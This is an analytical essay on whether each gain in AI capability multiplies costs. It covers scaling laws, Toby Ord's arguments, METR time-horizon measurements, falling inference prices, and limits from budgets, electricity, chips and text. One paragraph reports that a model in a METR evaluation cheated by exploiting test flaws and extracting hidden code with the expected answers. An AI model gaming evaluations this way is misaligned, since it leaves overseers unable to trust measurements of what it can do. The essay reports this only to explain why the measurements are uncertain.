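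Specialisation can reduce the resources an AI system needs to handle many different tasks. Drexler notes that some neural networks contain many expert parts and activate only the relevant ones, which can increase a network's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. He also thought it would be surprising if one network design were best at playing Go, recognising faces and translating. Since then, single language models have learned to translate, write programs and describe images, so developers haven't had to combine narrow systems to get general ability, though doing so may still take fewer resources.

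*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) makes an economic case for groups of specialists. The best models cost too much for most tasks, so businesses often choose cheaper ones that are good enough. Artificial general intelligence might therefore first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that delegate work to one another. For example, one agent finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends, and a coordinator writes the report.

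No agent in this example can produce the report alone, but that is mainly because each has different tools and skills. One general model with all the tools could presumably do the same job. The economic argument is a good reason to expect cheap specialists to become common, but it doesn't show that a group of them could match a single system that is several increments better.

Cooperating systems might avoid exponentially rising costs by sharing partial results. Suppose a problem requires five insights, and an attempt has a 10% chance of finding each one. If one attempt must find all five, it succeeds about once in 100,000 tries. But if the systems can recognise each insight and pass it on, each takes ten attempts on average, so all five take about 50. Science accumulates knowledge in much the same way, which helps explain how it has advanced so much without better brains. The method fails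 if nobody can tell a useful partial result from a mistake until the whole solution is complete.

Small human groups show both a benefit of cooperation and a limit to it. AI Impacts describes a 1932 study by Shaw in which groups of four solved reasoning problems much more often than individuals. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected them was usually not the one who proposed them. In 1952, Taylor and Faust found that groups also did better than individuals at a version of twenty questions, but groups of four did no better than pairs.

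### Waiting and communicating

Some work has to happen in order, however many workers are available. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the resulting limit. If a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, N workers speed it up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/N)

If 95% of the work can be divided among workers (f = 95%), twenty workers are 10.3 times as fast as one, and a thousand are 19.6 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% still takes as long as before.

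Loosemore recognises this problem, noting that nine women can't produce a baby in one month. But Loosemore expects slow experiments to be a distant limit, because companies complain that researchers are scarce and expensive, not that experiments take too long. Those complaints are weak evidence about what a thousandfold increase in researchers would do. At f = 95%, tripling a team from one worker to three would still make it 2.7 times as fast, so its managers would hardly notice a limit that would make most of a thousand workers useless. Loosemore's better argument is that more researchers might find faster ways to do the experiments, which would raise the limit.

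Amdahl's law applies to a single task of fixed size. A thousand systems that can't finish one project any faster might work on hundreds of others at the same time, which is valuable if the projects are independent. Working in parallel is less useful for recursive self-improvement, where each round depends on the results of the last. A speed superintelligence could shorten the steps that consist of thinking, but a collective can't, and neither can speed up a chemical reaction just by thinking faster.

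Communication takes time too. Ten systems form 45 pairs, while a thousand form 499,500, so they can't all consult one another about everything. A hierarchy needs far fewer connections. If each coordinator supervises ten others, a thousand workers need only 111 coordinators, but every layer has to summarise what it passes on and may leave out something important. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI groups to need fewer layers than human organisations, because AI agents can exchange information quickly and one coordinator could deal with every agent directly. They add that copies of one model would be less likely to pursue conflicting aims. But such copies would also be more likely to make the same mistakes and less likely to notice them.

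### When many systems cost less than a better one

Using many systems saves no energy per operation. On the same chips, a thousand systems that each perform 10²⁰ FLOP use as much energy as one system that performs 10²³. The physical limits on computing apply to the total computation, so a group can use less energy only if it solves the problem with fewer operations.

Suppose each step in difficulty divides p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, by r, and one increment of capability, which multiplies a system's cost by b, would make up for one step. For each step, a developer can then either pay b times as much for a better system or make r times as many attempts with the existing one, so repeated attempts are cheaper when r is smaller than b. If b is 10 and r is 3, a problem six steps harder requires either a system that costs a million times as much or 729 times as many attempts. If r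 is 30, it requires 729 million times as many attempts, and the better system is cheaper.

A developer pays to train a better system only once, but pays for repeated attempts at every new problem. Large numbers of copies therefore suit valuable problems that somebody has to solve only once. For example, a developer can test whether a faster algorithm for training AI works and then use it in every later system. The argument that many cooperating systems could avoid the cost is strongest for work like this, especially if the work divides into parts that the systems can check separately. It is weakest where each copy has practically no chance of success and nobody can recognise partial progress, because a million copies would then be little better than one and only a better system would help.

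## What an increment of capability has cost

The cost argument's second premise is that each increment of capability multiplies the cost by the same factor, b. The size of b also partly determines whether a developer should pay for a better system or for more copies of an existing one. Language models provide the best data for testing the premise, because developers have trained them over many orders of magnitude of compute and recorded how much they improved. The premise holds when ability is measured on some scales and fails on others, even for the same models and budgets.

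### Scaling laws for language models

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error or score to compute, data or size. The best known dates from 2020, when researchers at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their test loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it hasn't seen. It fell as a very small power of the training compute, C:

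L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Toby Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) inverts the formula to find the compute needed for a given improvement. Since 1/0.05 is 20, compute must rise as the 20th power of the improvement, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. This matches OpenAI's data, in which loss fell from 6 to 3 as compute grew a millionfold. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that another halving would take another factor of a million, and that "probably it's game over" at the one after that.

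Strictly speaking, this is a power law and not an exponential. It becomes exponential if each halving of the loss counts as one increment, but other increments give other answers:

| What counts as one increment | Compute multiplies by, for three increments in a row |
|---|---|
| Loss halves (6, 3, 1.5, 0.75) | 1 million, 1 million, 1 million |
| Loss falls by 1 (6, 5, 4, 3) | 38, 87, 315 |
| 1/loss rises by 1/6 (loss of 6, 3, 2, 1.5) | 1 million, 3,300, 315 |

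The cost of equal reductions in loss rises faster than exponentially. Ord measures accuracy as 1/loss, and the cost of equal gains in that measure rises more slowly than exponentially, though it is still enormous.

Halving the loss is also a bigger change than it sounds, because loss is a logarithm. A loss of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among about 400 equally likely tokens (e⁶), and a loss of 3 to a choice among about 20 (e³).

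Loss can't fall to zero, because nobody can predict text perfectly. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published a revised law that allows for this, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The researchers concluded that earlier models were too large for the amount of text they learned from, and that developers should increase N and D at about the same rate. The 1.69 is a floor on the loss, which no amount of compute removes. Ord notes that the Chinchilla curve bends on a chart where a power law would be straight, so better quality takes even more compute than a power law predicts, and he counts this as worse scaling. He is right about the total loss, but a floor would bend the curve in this way, and the part of the loss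 above the floor falls much faster than under the 2020 law. With the best split between N and D, halving that part takes about 90 times as much compute, rather than a million times as much.

Loss is hard to relate to anything people want from a model, so Ord also compares whole generations. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each noticeably better than the previous generation and used about 70 times as much training compute, so if a generation is one increment, b is about 70. Ord thinks better algorithms reduce the cost of every level by the same factor, which lowers C₀ but doesn't change b.

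Ord doesn't conclude that the companies were wrong to keep scaling. They had a lot of room to spend more, and he thinks even models costing thousands of times as much as any earlier experiment could be a good deal, given what those models might be able to do.

### Altman's logarithm and the value of a step

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also accepts the logarithmic relationship. In his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*, written while he was raising money to pay for the next increment, he said that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". By resources he chiefly meant training compute, data and inference compute. His claim is almost exactly the critics' second premise.

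Altman draws the opposite conclusion. He also says that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he sees no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop in the near future.

Suppose each increment costs ten times as much as the last. If it is worth only three times as much, the value per dollar falls by 70% with every increment, and investors will soon stop. If it is worth 20 times as much, the value per dollar doubles. If value grows super-exponentially, as Altman claimed, this multiple keeps growing and would eventually overtake any fixed cost multiple. Altman gave no measurements to support the claim, and he had an obvious interest in investors believing it. Ord, who has no such interest, also thinks it entirely possible that financial returns grow quickly while technical measures of quality improve slowly.

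Even so, an increment of capability can be worth more than it costs and still be out of reach. Someone has to fund it before the returns arrive, and there have to be enough chips and electricity.

### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The early scaling laws describe pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on two other uses of compute. One is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, typically on problems where a computer can check them. The other is longer inference, in which the model writes out more reasoning before it answers.

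OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows accuracy on a mathematics competition for elite high school students rising in nearly straight lines with the compute used for training and for answering. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so, as Ord points out, each equal gain in accuracy takes several times as much compute as the one before. He thinks charts like this can be highly misleading. But accuracy can't exceed 100%, so any method will show diminishing returns by the time a model gets nearly everything right.

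In a later essay, Ord argued that reinforcement learning scales surprisingly poorly, and that most of its gains come from teaching models to use longer chains of reasoning well. Models also improved somewhat at a fixed length of answer, but he thought this was too little to drive progress. If he is right, some of the cost has moved from training models to running them.

Scaling up reinforcement learning also added little to total training compute at first because it started from a small base. In 2026, Ord estimated that it could grow by about another factor of ten before it used as much compute as pre-training. Growing from a tenth of the pre-training compute to an equal amount raises the total by only 82%, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* similarly says that progress in early 2026 was unusually fast and would probably slow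 that year or the next, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending.

One reader of Ord's essays accepted that the returns to inference are logarithmic but doubted that this always matters. If a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, logarithmic returns would be no reason to refuse to pay for it. This is a good reply for problems that need solving only once, but it doesn't help with everyday work, where people compare the price of a query with what they would pay a person.

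### What agents cost by the hour

Ord made that comparison in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025). An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Ord measured ability by METR's task horizon at a 50% success rate. METR estimates this by timing skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, running each model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the results. When models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

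Ord divides the cost of running a model on a task at its horizon by the time the task takes a human, which gives an hourly rate he can compare with an engineer's. If horizons and total costs both tripled every year, the hourly rate would stay the same. If costs grew faster than horizons, the most capable agents would become less competitive with people.

He read the rates off a METR chart of performance against spending. A human engineer costs about $120 an hour whatever the length of the task. Grok 4 costs $0.40 an hour at its cheapest, but $13 near the limit of what it can do. OpenAI's o3 costs $40 an hour at its cheapest and $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time.

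GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. The shorter task therefore costs about $10 and the longer one $240, so a task 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. Over this range, GPT-5's cost rises as roughly the 3.3rd power of task length, whereas a human's cost rises in proportion to task length.

Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and infers that practical use of agents will lag further behind METR's trend over time. That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because he had only a handful of models, the correlation was weak, and he didn't plot cost against release date. METR's prices for OpenAI's models were also estimates based on an older model, and Ord suspects they were several times too high. His main chart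 ends with GPT-5, from August 2025, and horizons have lengthened a great deal since.

His longer-run figures are harder to dismiss. Over seven years, he writes, the number of parameters in leading models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they generate per task about 100,000-fold. If the computation per token is proportional to a model's size, the computation per task grew 400-million-fold. Horizons grew from a few seconds to a few hours, a factor of several thousand. For tasks at the horizon, the computation per hour of human work therefore grew roughly 100,000-fold. This overstates the increase because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Each operation also became much cheaper. Still, the figures show that longer horizons reflect more computation as well as better models.

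### The same progress on two scales

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score by jointly estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability. The best score has been rising by about 15 points a year. Over a similar period, METR's task horizons have been doubling about every four months, or eightfold a year. Both measures cover roughly the same models, so roughly the same resources produced both gains.

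If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows three- to sixfold, effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold a year, or by 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

| | Capabilities Index | Task horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 15 points | ×8 |
| Growth per order of magnitude of effective compute | 10 to 13 points | ×4 to ×6 |
| Effective compute for one step | ×6 to ×10 for 10 points | ×2.5 to ×3.1 for a doubling |
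| Relationship | exponential cost | power law |

These figures are only illustrative, because companies haven't published the training compute of their closed 2026 models. The calculation also leaves out inference, which rose too. By Ord's figure of a 100,000-fold increase over seven years, tokens per task grew about fivefold a year.

The second premise looks right on the index, where every ten points multiplies the effective compute required by about the same amount. On the horizon scale, effective compute rises only as about the 1.3rd to 1.6th power of the number of hours. Going from a one-hour horizon to two hours multiplies the compute required by 2.5 to 3.1, but going from ten hours to eleven multiplies it by less than 1.2. If the growth were exponential, every extra hour would multiply the compute by the same factor.

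The horizon also becomes exponential, with a b of 2.5 to 3.1, if it is measured in doublings instead of hours. The index is built so that each additional point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, much as Elo ratings do in chess. Conversely, then, if the index rises with the logarithm of compute, those odds rise as a power of compute.

The time horizon doesn't measure capability in steps of equal difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The same number of doublings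 can thus cost far more in one part of the range than in another.

The value of b may also change over time. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. If a ten-point gain used to take ten times as much training compute, and compute kept growing at the old rate, the same gain would now take only about 3.4 times as much. This calculation considers only training compute, so the difference may come from algorithms improving faster, but a developer paying for the next model would benefit either way.

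### How small gains in accuracy lengthen a task

A power law for horizons and a logarithm for test scores can both be true of one model. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, explain how. Suppose a task consists of a chain of steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the whole task. It completes t steps with probability pᵗ, so the length of chain that it completes half the time is

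H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

At p = 99%, H is 69 steps, and at p = 99.9%, it is 693. This improvement would raise the model's score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete a task ten times as long.

The gains in accuracy needed for each doubling keep shrinking:

| Steps completed half the time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
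| Accuracy per step | 50% | 70.7% | 84.1% | 91.7% | 95.8% | 97.9% | 98.9% |

This is a strong answer to anyone who infers from flattening test scores that progress is running out, but it doesn't show how much compute further progress would take. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% means eliminating nine mistakes out of ten. If mistakes became rarer as slowly as loss falls under the 2020 law, that would take 10²⁰ times as much compute, and completing longer chains would be as impractical as lowering loss. The illustration above suggests that far less compute is needed. If Sinha and colleagues' formula applied to METR's tasks, and a task's number of steps were proportional to its length, mistakes per step would have halved for every 2.5- to 3.1-fold increase in effective compute.

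The formula also applies when a developer keeps the old model and tries repeatedly. A model that completes 69 steps half the time completes 690 steps about once in 1,024 attempts. The more accurate model needs two attempts on average, so it would be cheaper even if each attempt cost 500 times as much. It would also leave far fewer wrong answers to check.

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task so simple that only reliability mattered. They gave each model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without room to reason, even the best model in the first group, which had 32 billion parameters, had the correct total less than half the time within 15 turns. Larger models lasted longer, and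 the gains showed no sign of diminishing with size, although the researchers had too few sizes from each family to fit a scaling law.

The formula assumes that p is constant, but the models' accuracy fell as they went on, partly because they were imitating their own mistakes. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models, including larger ones, made more errors in later turns. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected in this way. In a harder version, with many words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

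Taking a majority vote among parallel attempts helped only slightly. This is weak evidence against the idea that copies can replace a better system, because a vote can't help much once most copies have lost the correct total. In other respects the task is an easy case. People could in principle split up the addition, and a real project has many possible next steps, more than one correct plan and chances to notice and fix mistakes. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

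### How reliable the longest horizons are

METR warned people through much of 2026 not to read too much into its chart. In a note published in January, one of the original paper's main authors complained that people overstated the precision of the measurements (METR, 2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half.

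The main problem was a shortage of hard tasks. That month, METR (2026) introduced a revised set that increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR (2026) already described the new set as nearly saturated in its February progress report. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but the interval around that estimate ran from 5 hours to 66 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

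In March, METR (2026) tested how much its estimates depended on its own choices. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which flattened the fitted curve and extended its upper end. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved the model's results. Excluding tasks with public descriptions or solutions lowered the estimate to just over 7 hours, mainly because this removed a few research tasks on which Opus 4.6 had done very well. METR had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and in May it added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

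The problem got worse in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the model sometimes cheated by exploiting flaws in the tests, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, 71 hours (with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours) if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. It considered none of these figures robust.

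An error this large makes it pointless to ask what the latest doubling cost. It affects the long-run trend less, since that trend covers horizons from seconds to hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. In the illustration, with a doubling time 10% above or below four months, horizons would still grow in proportion to effective compute raised to a power between 0.55 and 0.85. One untested possibility is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

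The kind of task matters more than these details. METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, but followed a similar exponential trend. In the cost argument's terms, C₀ differs greatly between kinds of work, while b may be about the same. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are so unrealistic, and the sample of human testers so small and biased, that the graph shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

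Naam, who made the complexity argument in 2014, raises a more empirical objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, and finds much shorter horizons than the benchmark suggests. He says the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, at an 80% success rate, also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. A few months at one company is a short record, but if the difference lasts, an increment of useful work costs considerably more than the horizon figures imply.

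METR updated its tests in November (Kinniment, Shetty et al., *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new set, which includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models do worse where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There is no obvious way to place a useless design on a scale of hours, so these results don't show how much compute a good one would take.

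## How fast costs fall and budgets grow

An exponential cost stops progress only if the resources for paying it stop growing exponentially. Suppose effective compute multiplies by g every year, and each increment of capability multiplies the compute required by b. Then

increments per year = log g / log b

Take fifteenfold growth, a cautious figure for recent years. At b = 10, capability rises by 1.18 increments a year.

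Fifteenfold growth is roughly the product of three trends. The cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch research described in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. Each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier, according to the hardware adjustment in *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). Better algorithms contribute a factor of about three.

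| What keeps growing | Yearly growth in effective compute | Increments a year at b = 2 | At b = 10 | At b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and algorithms | ×15 | 3.9 | 1.18 | 0.59 |
| Spending and algorithms | ×10.5 | 3.4 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Spending and chips | ×5 | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Chips and algorithms | ×4.3 | 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Algorithms alone | ×3 | 1.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Nothing | ×1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

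Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so spending contributes 46% of the pace of progress, algorithms 41% and chips 13%. A larger b slows progress but doesn't change these shares. If one trend stops, progress slows by that trend's share, and capability stops rising only if all three stop.

### How much compute better algorithms save

The factor of three for algorithms is the least certain of these numbers. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 on how well language models predict text from Wikipedia or an older collection called the Penn Treebank. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token of training text counts for a little more every year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of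 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. This estimate covers only pre-training, not reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. They also found that growth in compute had improved the models more than better algorithms had.

A year later, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 38 benchmarks on one scale of capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using the method behind Epoch's Capabilities Index. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they estimated how much capability rises with compute alone from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which came in several sizes trained in the same way. They credited algorithms with the rest of the improvement at the frontier. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. The range runs from 1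 to 50 because the Llama generations give different results. The first two imply savings of four- or fivefold a year and the third implies twentyfold, and the researchers don't know why they differ.

Part of the uncertainty behind the wide range of 1 to 50 cancels out. If the third generation is the best guide, extra compute adds less capability than the other two imply. Each increment then takes more compute, and better algorithms must account for more of the past progress. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on this scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would have added about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed, within a range of 0.1 to 0.5. So without growth in compute, progress might have continued at between a fifth and nine tenths of its actual speed.

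That estimate treats algorithms and compute as separate, but they may not be. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much compute various innovations save at different scales. To match a transformer (the network design behind today's language models) trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9 compared with LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced. The savings were much larger at the scale of 2023's models, where the switch from LSTMs to transformers accounted for 72% of the gain, measured in logarithms. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Forecasts based on this trend are less reliable than a smooth yearly rate suggests, because the trend depends on a few rare design changes.

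If savings grow with scale, a developer whose compute stopped growing would lose some algorithmic progress too, and the table above understates the slowdown. But the same finding suggests that better algorithms can lower b, whereas Ord thinks they lower only C₀. Suppose b is 10, and a new design cuts costs tenfold at today's scale and a hundredfold at a scale a thousand times larger. Three increments then multiply the cost by 100 instead of 1,000, so b falls to 4.6. The 2012–2023 data can't show whether this has happened, because a version of Ho and colleagues' scaling law that let the exponents change predicted the results about as well as their preferred version did.

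### The price of the same performance

Savings in training reduce the cost of building a new system, but inference efficiency matters more for running many copies of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls inference efficiency the ideal measure. Its estimate of progress gives half the weight to the fall in inference prices and a sixth to each of three other measures.

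Those prices come from Gundlach and colleagues, who calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged, then kept the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software problems, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but its 90% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 32, so the price may not have fallen at all. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, because competition should keep profits on those low. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, the remaining drop was about threefold a year.

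Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model had the best score rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Both findings can hold because the best scores took far more computation. If prices fall tenfold and a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, the best score costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, progress at a fixed price was about half as fast as progress overall, but the difference was much smaller on the other two benchmarks.

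In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch estimated a faster fall. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports their finding that, across five benchmarks, the cost of a given level of performance had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of GPQA Diamond's questions correctly for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question. Costs fell by 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a level of performance, and by 32% a quarter two years later. Developers may charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, in which case part of the fall is in profits and not in the compute required. Emberson and Roodman didn't test this explanation.

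*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline. Across hundreds of models, the list price per token, adjusted for capability, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), with no decline in the last seven months. This index tracks the whole market, whereas the other two studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, which is closer to what a user pays for, and withdrew the result in the paper's first version. This doesn't contradict Epoch, because Zhu had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, and prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs.

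Zhu's checks also bear on the cost argument's first premise, that equal steps of ability mean something. They show that two scales can rank models in nearly the same order but put different numbers of steps between them. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor Zhu's capability scale showed signs that models had seen the questions in training. Leaving those six out barely changed the ranking of the models, but it changed the distances between them so much that, under one method, the estimated annual fall in price went from 59% to 32%.

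Cheaper inference strengthens the reply that many systems could replace one unaffordable system. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, a fixed budget can run five to ten times as many copies of the same system a year later. The extra copies help much less with long tasks that one mistake can ruin. If a system's chance of finishing halves with each extra hour, a developer who keeps retrying needs twice as many attempts per added hour. A tenfold fall in price then extends the longest affordable task by only about 3.3 hours.

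### The price of solving ARC-AGI-1

Results on the ARC-AGI-1 test show both how steep costs can be and how quickly they can fall. Each task gives a few examples of coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In December 2024, François Chollet, who devised the test, reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the cost of the higher score at about $3,000 per task, which implies about $17 for the lower one. These figures are rough because OpenAI had not yet put the model on sale.

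The extra compute roughly halved the failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. If every further halving had taken another 172-fold increase in compute, reaching a 2% failure rate would have cost more than $2 billion per task. In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 per task, a result verified by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. In less than two years, the price per task had fallen by a factor of about 5,800, while the failure rate had fallen from 12.5% to 2%.

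Few tasks have become cheaper so fast. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019 and was a famous target, so developers had both the time and the motivation to prepare for it. But the case shows the risk of measuring b on one model and projecting it forward. The steep cost of o3 was a very poor guide to what a score of 98% would soon cost.

### How long budgets can keep growing

Spending contributes the most to the pace of progress and has the clearest limit. The Financial Times counted about $725 billion of capital spending planned for 2026 at Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 77% more than in 2025. Alphabet alone now plans to spend $195–205 billion, according to Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher*. If the cost of the largest training runs kept growing 3.5-fold a year while total spending grew by 77%, training's share of the total would double every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach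 100% in less than seven years. Growth in training costs has to slow before then, but if it slowed to 77% a year, effective compute would still grow 7.6-fold a year, and progress would be only a quarter slower.

Money doesn't seem to be the tightest constraint yet. In August 2026, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. But the study covers one successful company in the near future, so it doesn't show that investors would pay for another decade of such growth.

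Electricity may run short before it becomes too expensive. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership. If training compute grows fivefold a year while the energy used per operation falls by a factor of 1.4 a year, power has to grow 3.6-fold a year, and a developer that needs one gigawatt now will need a terawatt in five or six years. At today's prices, data centres on that scale would cost $38 trillion, about a third of the world's annual economic output, so nobody could pay for such a training run soon, even though physics would allow it.

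Chip production also has to grow. Machine-learning hardware doubles in performance every 1.9 years, according to R&D World's summary of a Stanford report, so increasing compute fivefold each year takes about 3.5 times as many chips each year. Manufacturers can do this for a while by switching factories from other products to AI chips, but eventually they have to build factories at the same rate. China's developers face a tighter limit. Epoch AI expects Huawei's AI chips to improve substantially by 2030, but says export controls restrict the company's most important ways of scaling up.

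Text could run out sooner than any of these. Under the Chinchilla law, the text required grows as the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the text required grows 2.2-fold. At that rate, a developer that had used a tenth of the world's useful text would use up the rest in just under three years. Models can produce more training data themselves, most reliably in subjects like mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

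### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, from December 2025, Dettmers also argues that physical limits on hardware will soon end this growth. Chips must fetch data from memory before calculating with it, and fetching becomes slower and more expensive with distance. Smaller transistors make calculation cheaper but help memory much less. In his account, the graphics processors that do most AI computing stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, manufacturers have relied on gains they can make only once, such as faster memory, circuits designed for multiplying matrices, and shorter number formats. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed each time, but few bits are left to remove. Dettmers also expected improvements in connecting chips to run out soon, leaving perhaps one or two more years of useful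 scaling. After that, he thinks better hardware will no longer offset the exponentially rising cost of progress.

Similar predictions have failed before. *Limits of Superintelligence*, a 2016 essay, assumed that Moore's law was over, so a joule of energy would produce a fixed amount of machine intelligence, apart from minor gains from software. It concluded that AI could grow only as fast as industry built more machines, and that superintelligence was decades away. The essay was right that progress would depend heavily on building more machines, but chips kept improving, and gains from software turned out to matter about as much as spending.

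Dan Fu, who works on efficient AI computing at the University of California, San Diego, and Together AI, replied to Dettmers in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He accepted that hardware has limits but argued that AI was still far from them, because recent training runs had used only about a fifth of their chips' theoretical computing capacity. Developers had also used older hardware to train the models then available, and had yet to produce a model with the much larger clusters of newer chips.

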